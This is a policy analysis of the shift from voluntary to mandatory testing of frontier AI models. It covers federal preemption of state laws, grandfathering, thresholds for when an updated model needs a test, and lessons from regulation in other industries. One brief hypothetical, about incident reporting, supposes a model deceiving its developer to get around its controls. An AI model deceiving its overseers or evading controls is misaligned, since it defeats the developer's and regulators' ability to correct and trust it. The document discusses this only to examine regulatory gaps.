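The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would open a gap between state and federal enforcement. Section 9, which would stop states from enforcing certain duties on AI developers, would take effect on enactment. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, California could no longer fine a developer for breaking its safety framework from that day, but the federal duty to have a framework would not begin until 1 July 2028. During that year, a developer could drop its framework without legal penalty.

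Incident reporting would lapse for a shorter time. The new under secretary would have until 28 December 2027 to open a reporting channel. If a model deceived its developer in September to get around its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, the developer would have to tell law enforcement only when the incident put somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California now requires a report of such an incident within 15 days.

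From enactment, the bill would fill part of the gap by requiring developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. But that report describes the risk assessments a developer conducts under its framework, and for the first year no law would require developers to have one.

It is also unclear which state duties would end. The bill bars laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers but doesn't define "new". California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they predate the federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the opposite reading by naming the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the summary, which isn't part of the law. Khan expects similar litigation over OpenAI's proposal to preempt state laws on "the same frontier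 safety risks".

The ban on state enforcement might end cases about earlier conduct. If California were already suing a company for breaking its framework in 2026, the company could ask the court to dismiss the case as soon as the federal law took effect. Congress could prevent this by including a sentence that preserved state claims over earlier violations.

### The case for a single national rule

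Supporters of preemption argue that developers need one set of rules for a product they sell nationwide. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Representative Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI calls its version "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts the ones that work for the whole country.

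Frontier developers still face only a small patchwork of state rules, since only three states have passed frontier safety laws and those laws have much in common. The concern about a patchwork is stronger for the future, because other states could add audits or tests that conflict with one another.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also makes a good argument, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), that federal officials would do the work better. Illinois requires an audit that follows "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law does not explicitly empower any agency to write those standards. Because developers pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards and license auditors, drawing on decades of experience with complicated rules. This is a strong reason to have a federal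 law but a weaker reason to end state laws, because the two could operate together.

Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the state frontier safety laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the resulting standards. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reported that states could not have required tests before release.

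Bullock thinks the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. He expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law already covered. A state rule on chatbots for children could be displaced for the same reason if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock is more worried about laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable. He would accept a law under which each federal duty replaces only the matching state duty.

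Congress has shown little support for preemption with nothing in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

### Three ways to limit preemption

Congress could make federal law a minimum that states may exceed. Trahan's November summary would do this by keeping more protective state laws and preempting weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, would also reject a federal limit on how strict state laws can be. A minimum lets states respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress, but it gives up much of the uniformity that supporters of preemption want.

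A federal minimum can still leave a gap. California's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. If California's deadline ended on enactment and the federal one began six months later, neither would apply in the meantime. Some laws are also hard to rank. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only about deaths, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but covered many more incidents. Courts would need to know whether to compare whole laws or individual duties.

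Another option is to preempt state law only once the federal regime is operating. Developers that want a single rule would then have a reason to help the federal evaluator get ready and to lobby for its budget. But an administration hostile to state laws could declare the evaluator ready before it is, so someone outside the administration should confirm its readiness.

Congress could also limit preemption to functions it expressly takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Anthropic's framework would allow this only if Congress enacted a regime at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. Under the framework, complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

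These limits deal well with the breadth of preemption. But read literally, Anthropic's condition would be met as soon as Congress enacted a rigorous regime, so state law could end while the federal evaluators were still hiring. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness because its preemption starts at once, and unlike the June draft's, that preemption has no end date. The act is much narrower than the June draft, though. It covers only transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting, and it preserves state laws that protect children.

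| Proposal | State rules that would end | Timing | Could states go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Not on development |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "New substantive obligations" on transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting | From enactment, with no end date | Not on those subjects |
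| FRONTIER Act, November redraft | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Bill text still unpublished in late November | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Rules on functions that Congress expressly takes over | Once Congress enacts a rigorous regime | Yes, on everything else |

The simplest fix would be to end each state duty on the day the matching federal duty starts. In the example, California could enforce its rules on safety frameworks until 1 July 2028 and its rules on incident reporting until the federal channel opened. Neither duty would lapse, and in the meantime developers would only have to keep doing what California already requires.

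### Would testing agreements survive?

A testing statute would not automatically cancel developers' agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention these agreements, and it doesn't count giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as deployment. A developer could therefore still give CAISI an unreleased model without first publishing a report. But developers can leave the agreements at any time, and a mandate could weaken their reasons for staying. A company that now cooperates to show it is responsible could point to its legal compliance instead.

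Testers could lose access to model versions with reduced safeguards. OpenAI wants evaluations for federal purchasing to examine systems as deployed, with their safeguards on. If Congress used the same wording for the main testing duty, developers could comply without providing any other version. Before drafting the duty, Congress could ask CAISI for a confidential list of the access it already receives and make that access the legal minimum.

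Confidentiality could become a problem too. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from public-records requests, but only if the under secretary receives them under the verification section. A finding that a developer volunteered to CAISI under a separate agreement would instead depend on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. The law would protect compulsory disclosures more clearly than voluntary ones, which would discourage developers from offering anything extra. Congress could fix this by extending the exemption to findings shared under existing agreements.

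Joint research is the hardest activity to fit into a mandate. CAISI and a developer can currently try a new test and change it the following week. Khan points out that if the test became a legal requirement, CAISI would generally have to publish proposed changes and consider comments. CAISI could keep experimental work under the voluntary agreements, with separate staff, and move a test into the mandatory programme once outsiders had validated it.

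An American statute would give UK AISI no rights, so its access to models would still depend on developers' consent. Developers might offer less access if compulsory American tests took up their staff's time, and security rules could end that access altogether. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, barred foreign nationals from accessing the model. Read literally, an order like that would also exclude British testers, so any statute that restricts access to models should exempt allied governments' evaluators.

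### Recognising earlier and foreign tests

A new regulator can avoid much of the duplicate testing in a changeover by accepting tests that models have already undergone. If CAISI had recently tested a model's hacking ability and the new law covered both hacking and biological weapons, the regulator could ask only for the biology test. It would first need to check that the model hadn't changed, that CAISI had enough time and access, and that the test covered what the law required. The developer should also have to submit the results of every earlier government test, so that it can't submit only the good ones.

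The FRONTIER Act has no provision for accepting earlier tests, but it contains two safeguards that would be useful in a system that accepted them. The under secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. If a verifier discovered that its conclusions no longer held because a model had changed, it would have seven days to report this. With similar rules, a regulator could accept old results and still withdraw that acceptance later.

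Accepting foreign test results could save more time but carry a larger risk. Suppose the American, British and European authorities each need 20 business days to test a model for hacking ability. If they work one after another, the developer waits 60 days. If the British and Europeans accept the American result and then each spend four days on questions of their own, the developer waits 28. But if each full test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability, three independent tests would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time, while relying on the American test would leave the chance at 20 per cent. In practice the difference would be smaller, because evaluators use similar methods and tend to miss the same things.

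OpenAI proposes common standards so that countries can accept one another's audits. Khan agrees that this would reduce duplication but warns that a single set of standards is easier for industry to influence. Governments could start by accepting foreign results for well-understood hacking tests and keep running their own tests where methods are still disputed.

### Should existing models be exempt?

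Grandfathering exempts products already on the market from a new rule, permanently or for a set period. The EU, for example, gave older general-purpose models two extra years to comply. American proposals have no comparable general exemption, but some of their duties begin only when a developer releases something new, which has a similar effect.

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow made the best-known argument against such relief in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He compared the risk of a new law to the risk of a change in prices. Kaplow argued that a company makes better decisions if it bears the losses from changes it could have anticipated, because it has less reason to prepare if the government promises to protect it. He applied the argument to compensation, delayed start dates and exemptions. He also thought investors could often spread the risk themselves by insuring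 or holding shares in many companies.

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million during training on the records and software that outside testers will need, or $6 million to add them later, and that there is a 50 per cent chance Congress will require testing. If the law would cover existing models, waiting has an expected cost of $3 million, so the developer should prepare during training. If the law would exempt them, waiting costs nothing, and the developer won't prepare. These figures are invented, but the result depends only on whether the later cost, multiplied by the chance of the law, exceeds the cost now.

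One reply is that people are entitled to rely on the law as it stands, so it would be unfair to fine a developer for releasing an untested model when no law required a test. But a duty to test a model that is still on sale is easier to defend because it applies to what the developer does from now on. Frank Michelman also argued in his 1967 article *Property, Utility, and Fairness* that people who see the government impose losses without compensation may become demoralised and invest less.

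In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), Steven Shavell gave an economic reason for some exemptions. Altering something that already exists can cost far more than building it differently at the start, and the benefit may not justify the extra cost. Kaplow's argument also assumes that the new law is worth preparing for. If Congress adopts a bad test, money spent preparing for it is wasted.

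For frontier models, these replies are a better reason to keep a model available during its test than to skip the test. Testing costs little compared with training, but suddenly withdrawing a model could harm customers, such as a hospital that has built its software around it. Congress could therefore let existing models stay on sale while evaluators tested them, starting with the most capable, unless officials found an urgent danger. Accepting earlier voluntary tests would also fit Kaplow's argument, because it would reward the companies that prepared.

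### A model released one week before the start date

A permanent exemption matters less as a model becomes obsolete, but developers often keep a model's name while changing what it can do. Suppose a law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires a government test for every new or substantially modified model. On 24 June 2027, a developer releases a model that solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer then updates the model on the 24th of every month, raising its score by 3 percentage points each time. By 24 June 2028, the model solves 76 per cent of the tasks.

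If the law counts an update as substantial when it scores at least 5 points higher than the previous version, none of the 12 updates qualifies, and the model nearly doubles its score without a compulsory test. Comparing each update with the last version the government tested would usually prevent this, but the government has not tested any version of this model. The law therefore needs to compare updates with another version, such as the one on sale the day the law takes effect.

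| An update needs a test if it scores at least | First test | Tests by 24 June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points above the previous version | Never | 0 |
| 5 points above the starting version or the last tested one | 24 August 2027 | 6 |
| 10 points above the starting version or the last tested one | 24 October 2027 | 3 |

With a low threshold, evaluators find changes sooner but spend more time testing. If each test took 30 days, six tests would occupy a team for half the year. Small changes are also hard to measure. If two versions each attempted a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 7 points, so chance alone would often trigger a 5-point rule. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the error.

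The FRONTIER Act uses "substantial modification" to decide when a developer must publish a new report, not when the government must test a model. It defines the term as a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The updates in the example add no features and only make the model better at hacking, so a developer could argue that none of them counts. The under secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. These could include gains in capability, but a developer might challenge any that went beyond the definition.

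Anthropic would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The second condition is useful because a model can become more dangerous when its developer relaxes its refusals, even if its abilities stay the same. The weakness of the first condition is that it compares each version with the previous one. In the example, the most capable earlier model is always last month's version, so if "materially" means 5 points, no update ever meets this condition.

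Both proposals have a backstop that doesn't depend on these definitions. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover every model a developer offers to the public, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report on very large developers at least twice a year. A law built around government tests could instead set a deadline for testing every covered model still on sale a year after the law took effect. The model in the example would then need a test by 1 July 2028, however the developer had divided up its updates.

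## What do similar changes in other industries show?

No law has required outside testing of frontier AI for long enough to show how the requirement works in practice, but older industries have more experience. American electricity companies and pipeline operators went from voluntary rules to binding ones, and the Defense Department tried to replace its contractors' self-assessments with outside assessments. The European Union tightened its rules for medical devices when few organisations were ready to apply them. In 2001 the FDA proposed making its voluntary system for genetically engineered crops mandatory, but it kept the system voluntary.

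### Electricity: the industry's own standards become law

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the local utility's operators. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The industry already had standards meant to prevent this. In 1968, after an earlier blackout, utilities had set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote standards on matters such as operator training and emergency planning but could not fine companies for ignoring them. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had violated several of these standards before the 2003 blackout, and their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory.

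Congress made reliability standards for the US power grid mandatory in 2005. The statute told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards. FERC could approve a standard or send it back, but could not write one itself. FERC issued its procedures in February 2006 and chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) that summer. NERC then proposed 107 standards, most of them based on its existing rules.

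Many of NERC's electric reliability standards weren't ready to become mandatory. FERC set aside 24 because regional organisations first had to develop their own standards, according to ACHR News' *Regulators Propose to Approve 83 Electric Reliability Standards* (2006). FERC conceded that "much work remains" on the standards but thought making the other 83 enforceable by June 2007 was in the public interest. The final order, FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), approved all 83 and required NERC to improve 56 of them. Once the standards were enforceable, violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

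FERC (2007) announced that the start date would move by only two weeks, from 4 to 18 June, because GAO, the congressional audit agency, had decided that Congress was entitled to more time to examine the rule. FERC also told NERC to concentrate on the most serious violations until the end of the year. Companies that were new to the standards therefore had about six months to learn them before full enforcement began.

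NERC later built up a backlog of thousands of open cases because it put minor violations through much the same procedure as serious ones. In 2012 FERC approved a simpler process, under which a company that had already fixed a minor problem could record it without paying a penalty. An AI law that used the same procedure for a late form and an escaped model would probably produce a similar backlog.

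It is hard to measure whether the mandate made the grid more reliable. Most power cuts begin on local lines that NERC's standards don't cover, and disasters like the one in 2003 are rare. Suppose they happen on average once every 38 years, the interval between the great north-eastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003. Even if the law had achieved nothing, there would be a 61 per cent chance (*e*^(−19/38)) of going 19 years without another, so a quiet period that long is weak evidence that the standards work.

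Winter preparation at power stations is a better example because it stayed voluntary for longer. After a freeze disabled power stations in Texas in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better protection against cold, but NERC published only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze disabled power stations across the state. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. FERC approved mandatory winter standards soon afterwards. The 2021 storm was much worse than the earlier one, so a binding rule might not have prevented the failure, but too few companies had clearly prepared under the voluntary guidance.

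In some ways the electricity industry had an easier task than AI developers would. Engineers had decades of experience with the failures the standards addressed, and NERC's regional bodies were already checking compliance. Utilities could usually recover compliance costs from customers through regulated prices. Frontier developers have no common standard, but their separate safety frameworks share some basic duties. Congress could copy FERC's method by making the existing versions of those duties binding and ordering specific improvements by a set date.

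### Pipelines: emergency orders and a rewrite

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. For two decades it relied on voluntary guidelines and had few people to promote them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that the agency's pipeline security staff had fallen from 14 in 2013 to one in 2014.

On 7 May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers queued for petrol. Three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding directive for pipelines. It could act this fast because the law lets it issue emergency security directives without public consultation, subject to ratification by a government board.

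That first directive required fairly little. Operators had to name a cybersecurity coordinator, as the head of TSA told Congress (Business Insurance's *TSA hasn’t fully addressed pipeline cybersecurity issues*), and report incidents within 12 hours. According to GAO, they also had to compare their practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines, identify any gaps and report the results. Companies could therefore assess themselves against guidelines they already knew, and TSA learned how closely they had followed them.

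A second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections and caused more difficulty. Operators complained that it imposed rules suited to office computers on the systems that control pumps and valves. An office computer can restart overnight to install a security fix, but restarting a control system may mean stopping the pipeline.

Operators could ask TSA to approve a different measure, and they made more than 380 requests, a number TSA called "unprecedented" (Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*). The directive covered roughly 100 operators, an average of nearly four requests each. TSA had received no notice that a requirement had disrupted a pipeline, which suggests that allowing these requests helped prevent disruptions. But each request took specialists' time at both the company and the agency.

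TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022, this time with "extensive input" from the industry (TSA, 2022). The new version set outcomes and let each company propose how to achieve them. For instance, a company had to ensure that its pipeline could keep running safely if hackers took over its office network, but it could choose how to separate the two systems. TSA then had to approve the company's plan, and the company had to follow it. California's SB 53 does not require developers to get their frameworks approved.

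TSA also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours and narrowed the definition of an incident. The law firm Bracewell (2022) still considered the demands strict and questioned whether the new approach gave companies enough flexibility.

Nobody has shown how much the directives reduced successful attacks, but they got companies to act within weeks, which the guidelines had not done in 20 years. TSA was slower with its own work. In 2019, GAO recommended that TSA update its 2010 plan for responding to pipeline incidents, and TSA officials were still revising it in November 2024 (ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*). That same month, TSA proposed a permanent regulation to replace the directives, which it had been renewing each year (a notice on govinfo records the board's ratification of the 2022 versions).

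An AI emergency could produce a similar rush, but TSA had two advantages that an AI agency would lack. It already had the legal power to issue binding orders, and security specialists already knew how to defend against ransomware. A hurried order to test models for loss of control could not prescribe equally reliable methods. TSA was also regulating pipelines already in operation, so its slow decisions did not delay new products. If Congress legislates in a hurry after an AI disaster, it should set a date for revising the rules and let developers propose equivalent tests.

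### Defence contractors: outside assessment suspended before it began

The Defense Department shares sensitive information with many of its roughly 200,000 contractors. Since 2016 it has required those that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. The requirements were binding, but the department largely took companies' word that they met them. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

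The department responded by establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. A company would need a certificate at the right level to win a contract. Companies with only the least sensitive information could assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive defence information would need an assessment by an accredited private assessor every three years, and government assessors would check a small group with the most critical information.

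Contractors objected to the complexity and cost, so in November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels instead of five. The department took until November 2025 to finish the regulations and start the first phase, which required self-assessments. The second phase, in which new contracts would start to require outside assessment, was due on 10 November 2026.

By December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations. Another 14 had passed the government's security assessment and were awaiting authorisation, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. In its 2023 proposal, the department estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment every three years, or roughly 25,500 assessments a year. Each of the 92 organisations would have to complete about 280 a year. Only 290 people had qualified to lead an assessment, so each would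 have to lead nearly 90 a year. The organisations would have needed to grow a great deal to meet this demand, though the department planned to phase it in, which gave them some time.

GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they couldn't control the private sector and could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO answered that waivers wouldn't fix a shortage and that granting many could defeat the programme's purpose. The department agreed to prepare a plan.

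The Department of War suspended the second phase of its CMMC programme on 13 July (Department of War's *About CMMC*). Officials cited the shortage of assessors as one reason, SecurityWeek reported. The department put more emphasis on the cost to small businesses and appointed a task force to review the whole programme in 60 days. In a memo of 3 September, it told contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirement from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

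The cost estimates varied widely because they included different things. The department had put the price of an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768. The Small Business Administration estimated $593,800 per certification for a small company that needed an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself. If the agency's two estimates are comparable, suspending outside assessment removes only about a third of the cost. Much of the rest may be for security measures that companies' contracts had required since 2016. A mandate can look more expensive than it is if critics include the cost of overdue compliance with earlier rules.

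Despite the suspension, companies must still assess themselves and meet the security requirements, and the government can sue those that make false claims. On 3 November two related aerospace contractors agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to implement required protections and submit accurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not need to show that anyone had broken into their systems. But the alleged failures dated back to January 2018, and an outside assessor working on a three-year cycle might have found them much sooner.

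Some private demand for assessments continued during the pause. In a survey that summer by Redspin, a company with its own CMMC assessors, 78.2 per cent of contractors said they were continuing towards certification or already had it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Only 23.3 per cent of large contractors in the survey were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers, so some companies may still need a certificate to keep their customers. However, Redspin benefits from demand for assessments, and companies interested in certification may have been more likely to answer.

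By late November the department had not restarted the second phase. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps in October. The task force also concluded that clearer labels on sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs, as the head of a five-person company told a House hearing (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). His company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment. When officials label a whole package of documents as sensitive because of one drawing, every supplier that handles the package needs the stricter protection. A vague definition of a "substantial" model update could increase the number of AI evaluations in the same way.

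Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also questioned how much certification proves, since it records compliance at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that nothing could replace third-party verification, but it too has an interest in the programme. Neither side had much evidence, because the department suspended the second phase before anyone could compare contractors required to have an outside assessment with those that assessed themselves.

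Like CMMC, proposals to stop federal agencies from using unevaluated AI models rely on the government's power as a customer. The main difference is that the roughly five frontier developers could easily afford assessments that a five-person company can't, so cost, a major reason CMMC was stopped, would be a much weaker objection. However, evaluators of frontier models have no settled checklist like CMMC's 110 requirements.

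### Medical devices: too few certifying bodies

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation replaced one mandatory regime with a stricter one. European law already required manufacturers to have most higher-risk devices certified before selling them. The certifiers, called notified bodies, are mostly private organisations. National authorities approve them, and manufacturers choose and pay them.

In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A notified body had approved the company's quality system without uncovering the fraud. Partly in response, the new regulation required more clinical evidence and closer supervision of the notified bodies. It also created a queue by requiring every notified body to apply for approval again and devices already on sale to get new certificates.

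The EU's Medical Device Regulation entered into force in May 2017 and was due to apply from May 2020, but the authorities did not approve the first notified body (an organisation that assesses devices before they can be sold) until January 2019. In 2020 the EU postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic. About 20 notified bodies had approval by May 2021, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Most existing certificates could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest.

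That was still not enough time. In a January 2023 proposal, the European Commission reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and the Commission expected only about 7,000 new ones by then. Hospitals risked losing safe devices because they could not be recertified in time.

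In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk medical devices and the end of 2028 for most others. A manufacturer qualified for the extension only if it had applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by September 2024. This protected companies that were waiting for certification without rewarding those that had not applied. The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules had no such condition.

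Researchers cannot yet tell whether the regulation has made devices safer. The EU's public device database, which should help them find out, has run years late, and its first parts were not due to become compulsory until May 2026. Some doctors have reported that manufacturers stopped selling specialised products, such as heart devices for small children, because recertification cost more than they could earn back in such a small market.

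Extending a deadline would carry different risks for frontier AI than for medical devices. A hip implant sold for ten years has a long record of use in patients, so leaving it on the market for another four is usually a modest risk. An AI law that postponed testing for four years would exempt several generations of new models, and nobody would know beforehand what they could do.

### Engineered crops: a mandate the FDA proposed and dropped

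The FDA set out its policy on genetically engineered plants in 1992 and completed its first consultations with developers in 1994. A developer meets FDA officials to discuss the safety and nutrition of a new food, then sends them a summary of its assessment. The agency evaluates the summary and replies by letter. No law requires developers to go through this process before selling an engineered crop as food.

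In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make notice compulsory for new bioengineered foods. Its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) would have required developers to submit data about each new food at least 120 days before selling it. According to BioCentury's *FDA proposes new biotech food policies* (2001), the agency stressed that it wanted mandatory notice, not a power to approve each product. The equivalent for AI would be compulsory evaluation without blocking power.

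The FDA said it proposed the change because a series of meetings had shown public support for a mandatory and more transparent process. No disaster or wave of refusals had prompted the proposal, and the FDA said that the voluntary process had worked well and that every such food on the market had gone through it. In its comment on the proposal, the supermarkets' trade association repeated the FDA's view that consultation was working (FMI, 2001). Just Food reported that consumer groups, food companies and the biotechnology industry reacted very differently to the plan.

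The FDA published the proposal on 18 January 2001 but never issued a final rule, and the reasons are less clear than the timing. President George W. Bush took office two days later with less interest in new regulation. A federal court had upheld the voluntary policy the previous September, so the agency was under no legal pressure to change it. Probably the most important reason was that, by the agency's own account, every developer was already taking part, so a mandate would have used up officials' time and political support without bringing in any new companies.

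Developers seem to have kept taking part. The FDA has since completed consultations on more than 150 engineered plant varieties, and its 2024 guidance on gene-edited plants kept the process voluntary. Developers had good reasons to participate. Christine Cochran explains that completing a consultation gave a company a credential showing it had met the "prevailing standard of care" (Cochran, in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*). This could help if the company was later sued. Grain traders and food manufacturers were also reluctant to buy a crop that might cause a scandal.

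Full participation did not guarantee thorough reviews. GAO reported in 2002 that experts considered the safety tests adequate, but it recommended that the FDA check some of the companies' raw data at random. In 2003, *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, by Doug Gurian-Sherman of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, examined 14 consultations. It reported that the FDA had asked for more data in six of them and that developers had not supplied it in three of those six. The sample is small and the group favoured mandatory review, but the finding shows that a company can take part in a voluntary review and still not supply data the regulator requests, a problem that would not appear in participation figures.

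The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that genetically engineered foods on the market were less safe to eat than conventional ones. This record supports the FDA's decision to leave its consultation process unchanged, but it doesn't prove that consultation kept the foods safe, because the products might have carried little risk anyway.

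The FDA's consultation process was also less voluntary than it looks. The Agriculture Department controlled field trials of many engineered crops, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to approve the pesticides that some of them produced. The FDA could take unsafe food off the market. A developer that skipped the consultation therefore risked trouble with an agency that probably already knew about its crop. CAISI has no comparable power over a developer that declines a test, and frontier models have already attacked other companies' computers. The FDA case is good evidence that developers will keep cooperating when other laws and their customers give them reason to, but much weaker evidence about a system with little legal force.

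### Standards, assessors and deadlines compared

| Case | Did the new regime reuse existing standards? | Assessors at the start | Did the dates hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, mostly NERC's own | NERC and its regional bodies, already at work | Yes, apart from a two-week delay |
| Pipelines | The first directive did; the second added new measures | TSA's small staff, with no private certifiers needed | Yes, but TSA rewrote the second directive after a year |
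| Defence contractors | Yes, NIST's security requirements | 92 organisations eleven months before the planned start | Yes for self-assessment; outside assessment suspended |
| Medical devices | In part, with stricter requirements | About 20 notified bodies | No, the EU extended them twice |
| Engineered crops | The proposal would have kept the existing consultations | FDA staff, already doing the reviews | The FDA never finished the rule |

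Five cases, chosen to illustrate different outcomes, can't establish how often a changeover succeeds. They also come from industries whose products change slowly. A defence contractor's CMMC certificate was meant to last three years and a European device certificate can last five, while a frontier developer may release several models in a single year. Even at the slower pace, CMMC fell behind NIST's security requirements. NIST revised them in May 2024, but the programme still used the previous version two years later. Officials at the accreditation body told GAO that updating the training and exams alone could take up to a year.

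Reusing existing standards seems to help a new requirement start on time, but it is not enough on its own. It worked for electricity, and the pipeline directive that relied on TSA's guidelines caused less trouble than the one that introduced new measures. CMMC, however, reused standards that had bound contractors for years and still failed to reach the stage of outside assessment.

A shortage of assessors did more damage. Both regimes that needed many private assessors missed their start dates, and in both the government had to approve assessors before they could begin work. The EU and the Defense Department announced start dates before they knew how long those approvals would take. An AI law that relied on licensed verifiers would risk the same mistake, which is a reason to begin licensing verifiers well before developers need to hire them.

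Having enough assessors for the number of products would be a much smaller problem for AI. CMMC had about 830 companies for each authorised organisation, and in late 2022 the EU had more than 500 expiring certificates for each notified body. If frontier developers submitted 30 models a year, the few dozen existing evaluation organisations would have about one each. But only some of those organisations could test models for biological weapons risks or run dangerous hacking tests safely, and a licence would not give the others that ability. Frontier AI is therefore more likely to run short of particular skills than of organisations, and a regulator that counted only licences might miss this shortage.

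Requirements that companies could meet themselves generally took effect on schedule. Contractors started their self-assessments in November 2025 as planned, and pipeline operators reported incidents under the first directive within weeks of the Colonial attack. Fixed dates also worked for SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose rules. For outside testing, a legislature could copy the condition in the EU's device extension and, if evaluators fell behind, give more time only to developers that had already submitted their models and records.

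## When is an imperfect voluntary regime worth keeping?

A legislature can leave testing voluntary, as the FDA did with its crop consultations, or keep the voluntary regime for a few years while it prepares a law. The existing regime for frontier AI has obvious faults, but so would a mandate that began with weak tests and too few evaluators, and the changeover would take time and money. It is fairer to compare the existing regime with the mandate a government could actually introduce than with an ideal one.

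### The case for keeping it

The American and British governments both rely on voluntary testing. The Trump administration chose it in a June order that disclaims any power to license models. In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, so UK AISI continues to test models only when developers agree.

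In comments on AI policy that NTIA summarised in 2024, the Business Roundtable wanted companies to assess themselves, and the trade association TechNet thought it premature to require outside audits. OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release, but it has since proposed making government tests mandatory once CAISI is ready.

Poor tests do less damage in a voluntary regime. CAISI and a developer can abandon a useless test, but developers would have to keep running a compulsory one until the agency formally replaced it. This matters a lot because evaluators still have no accepted measure for loss of control.

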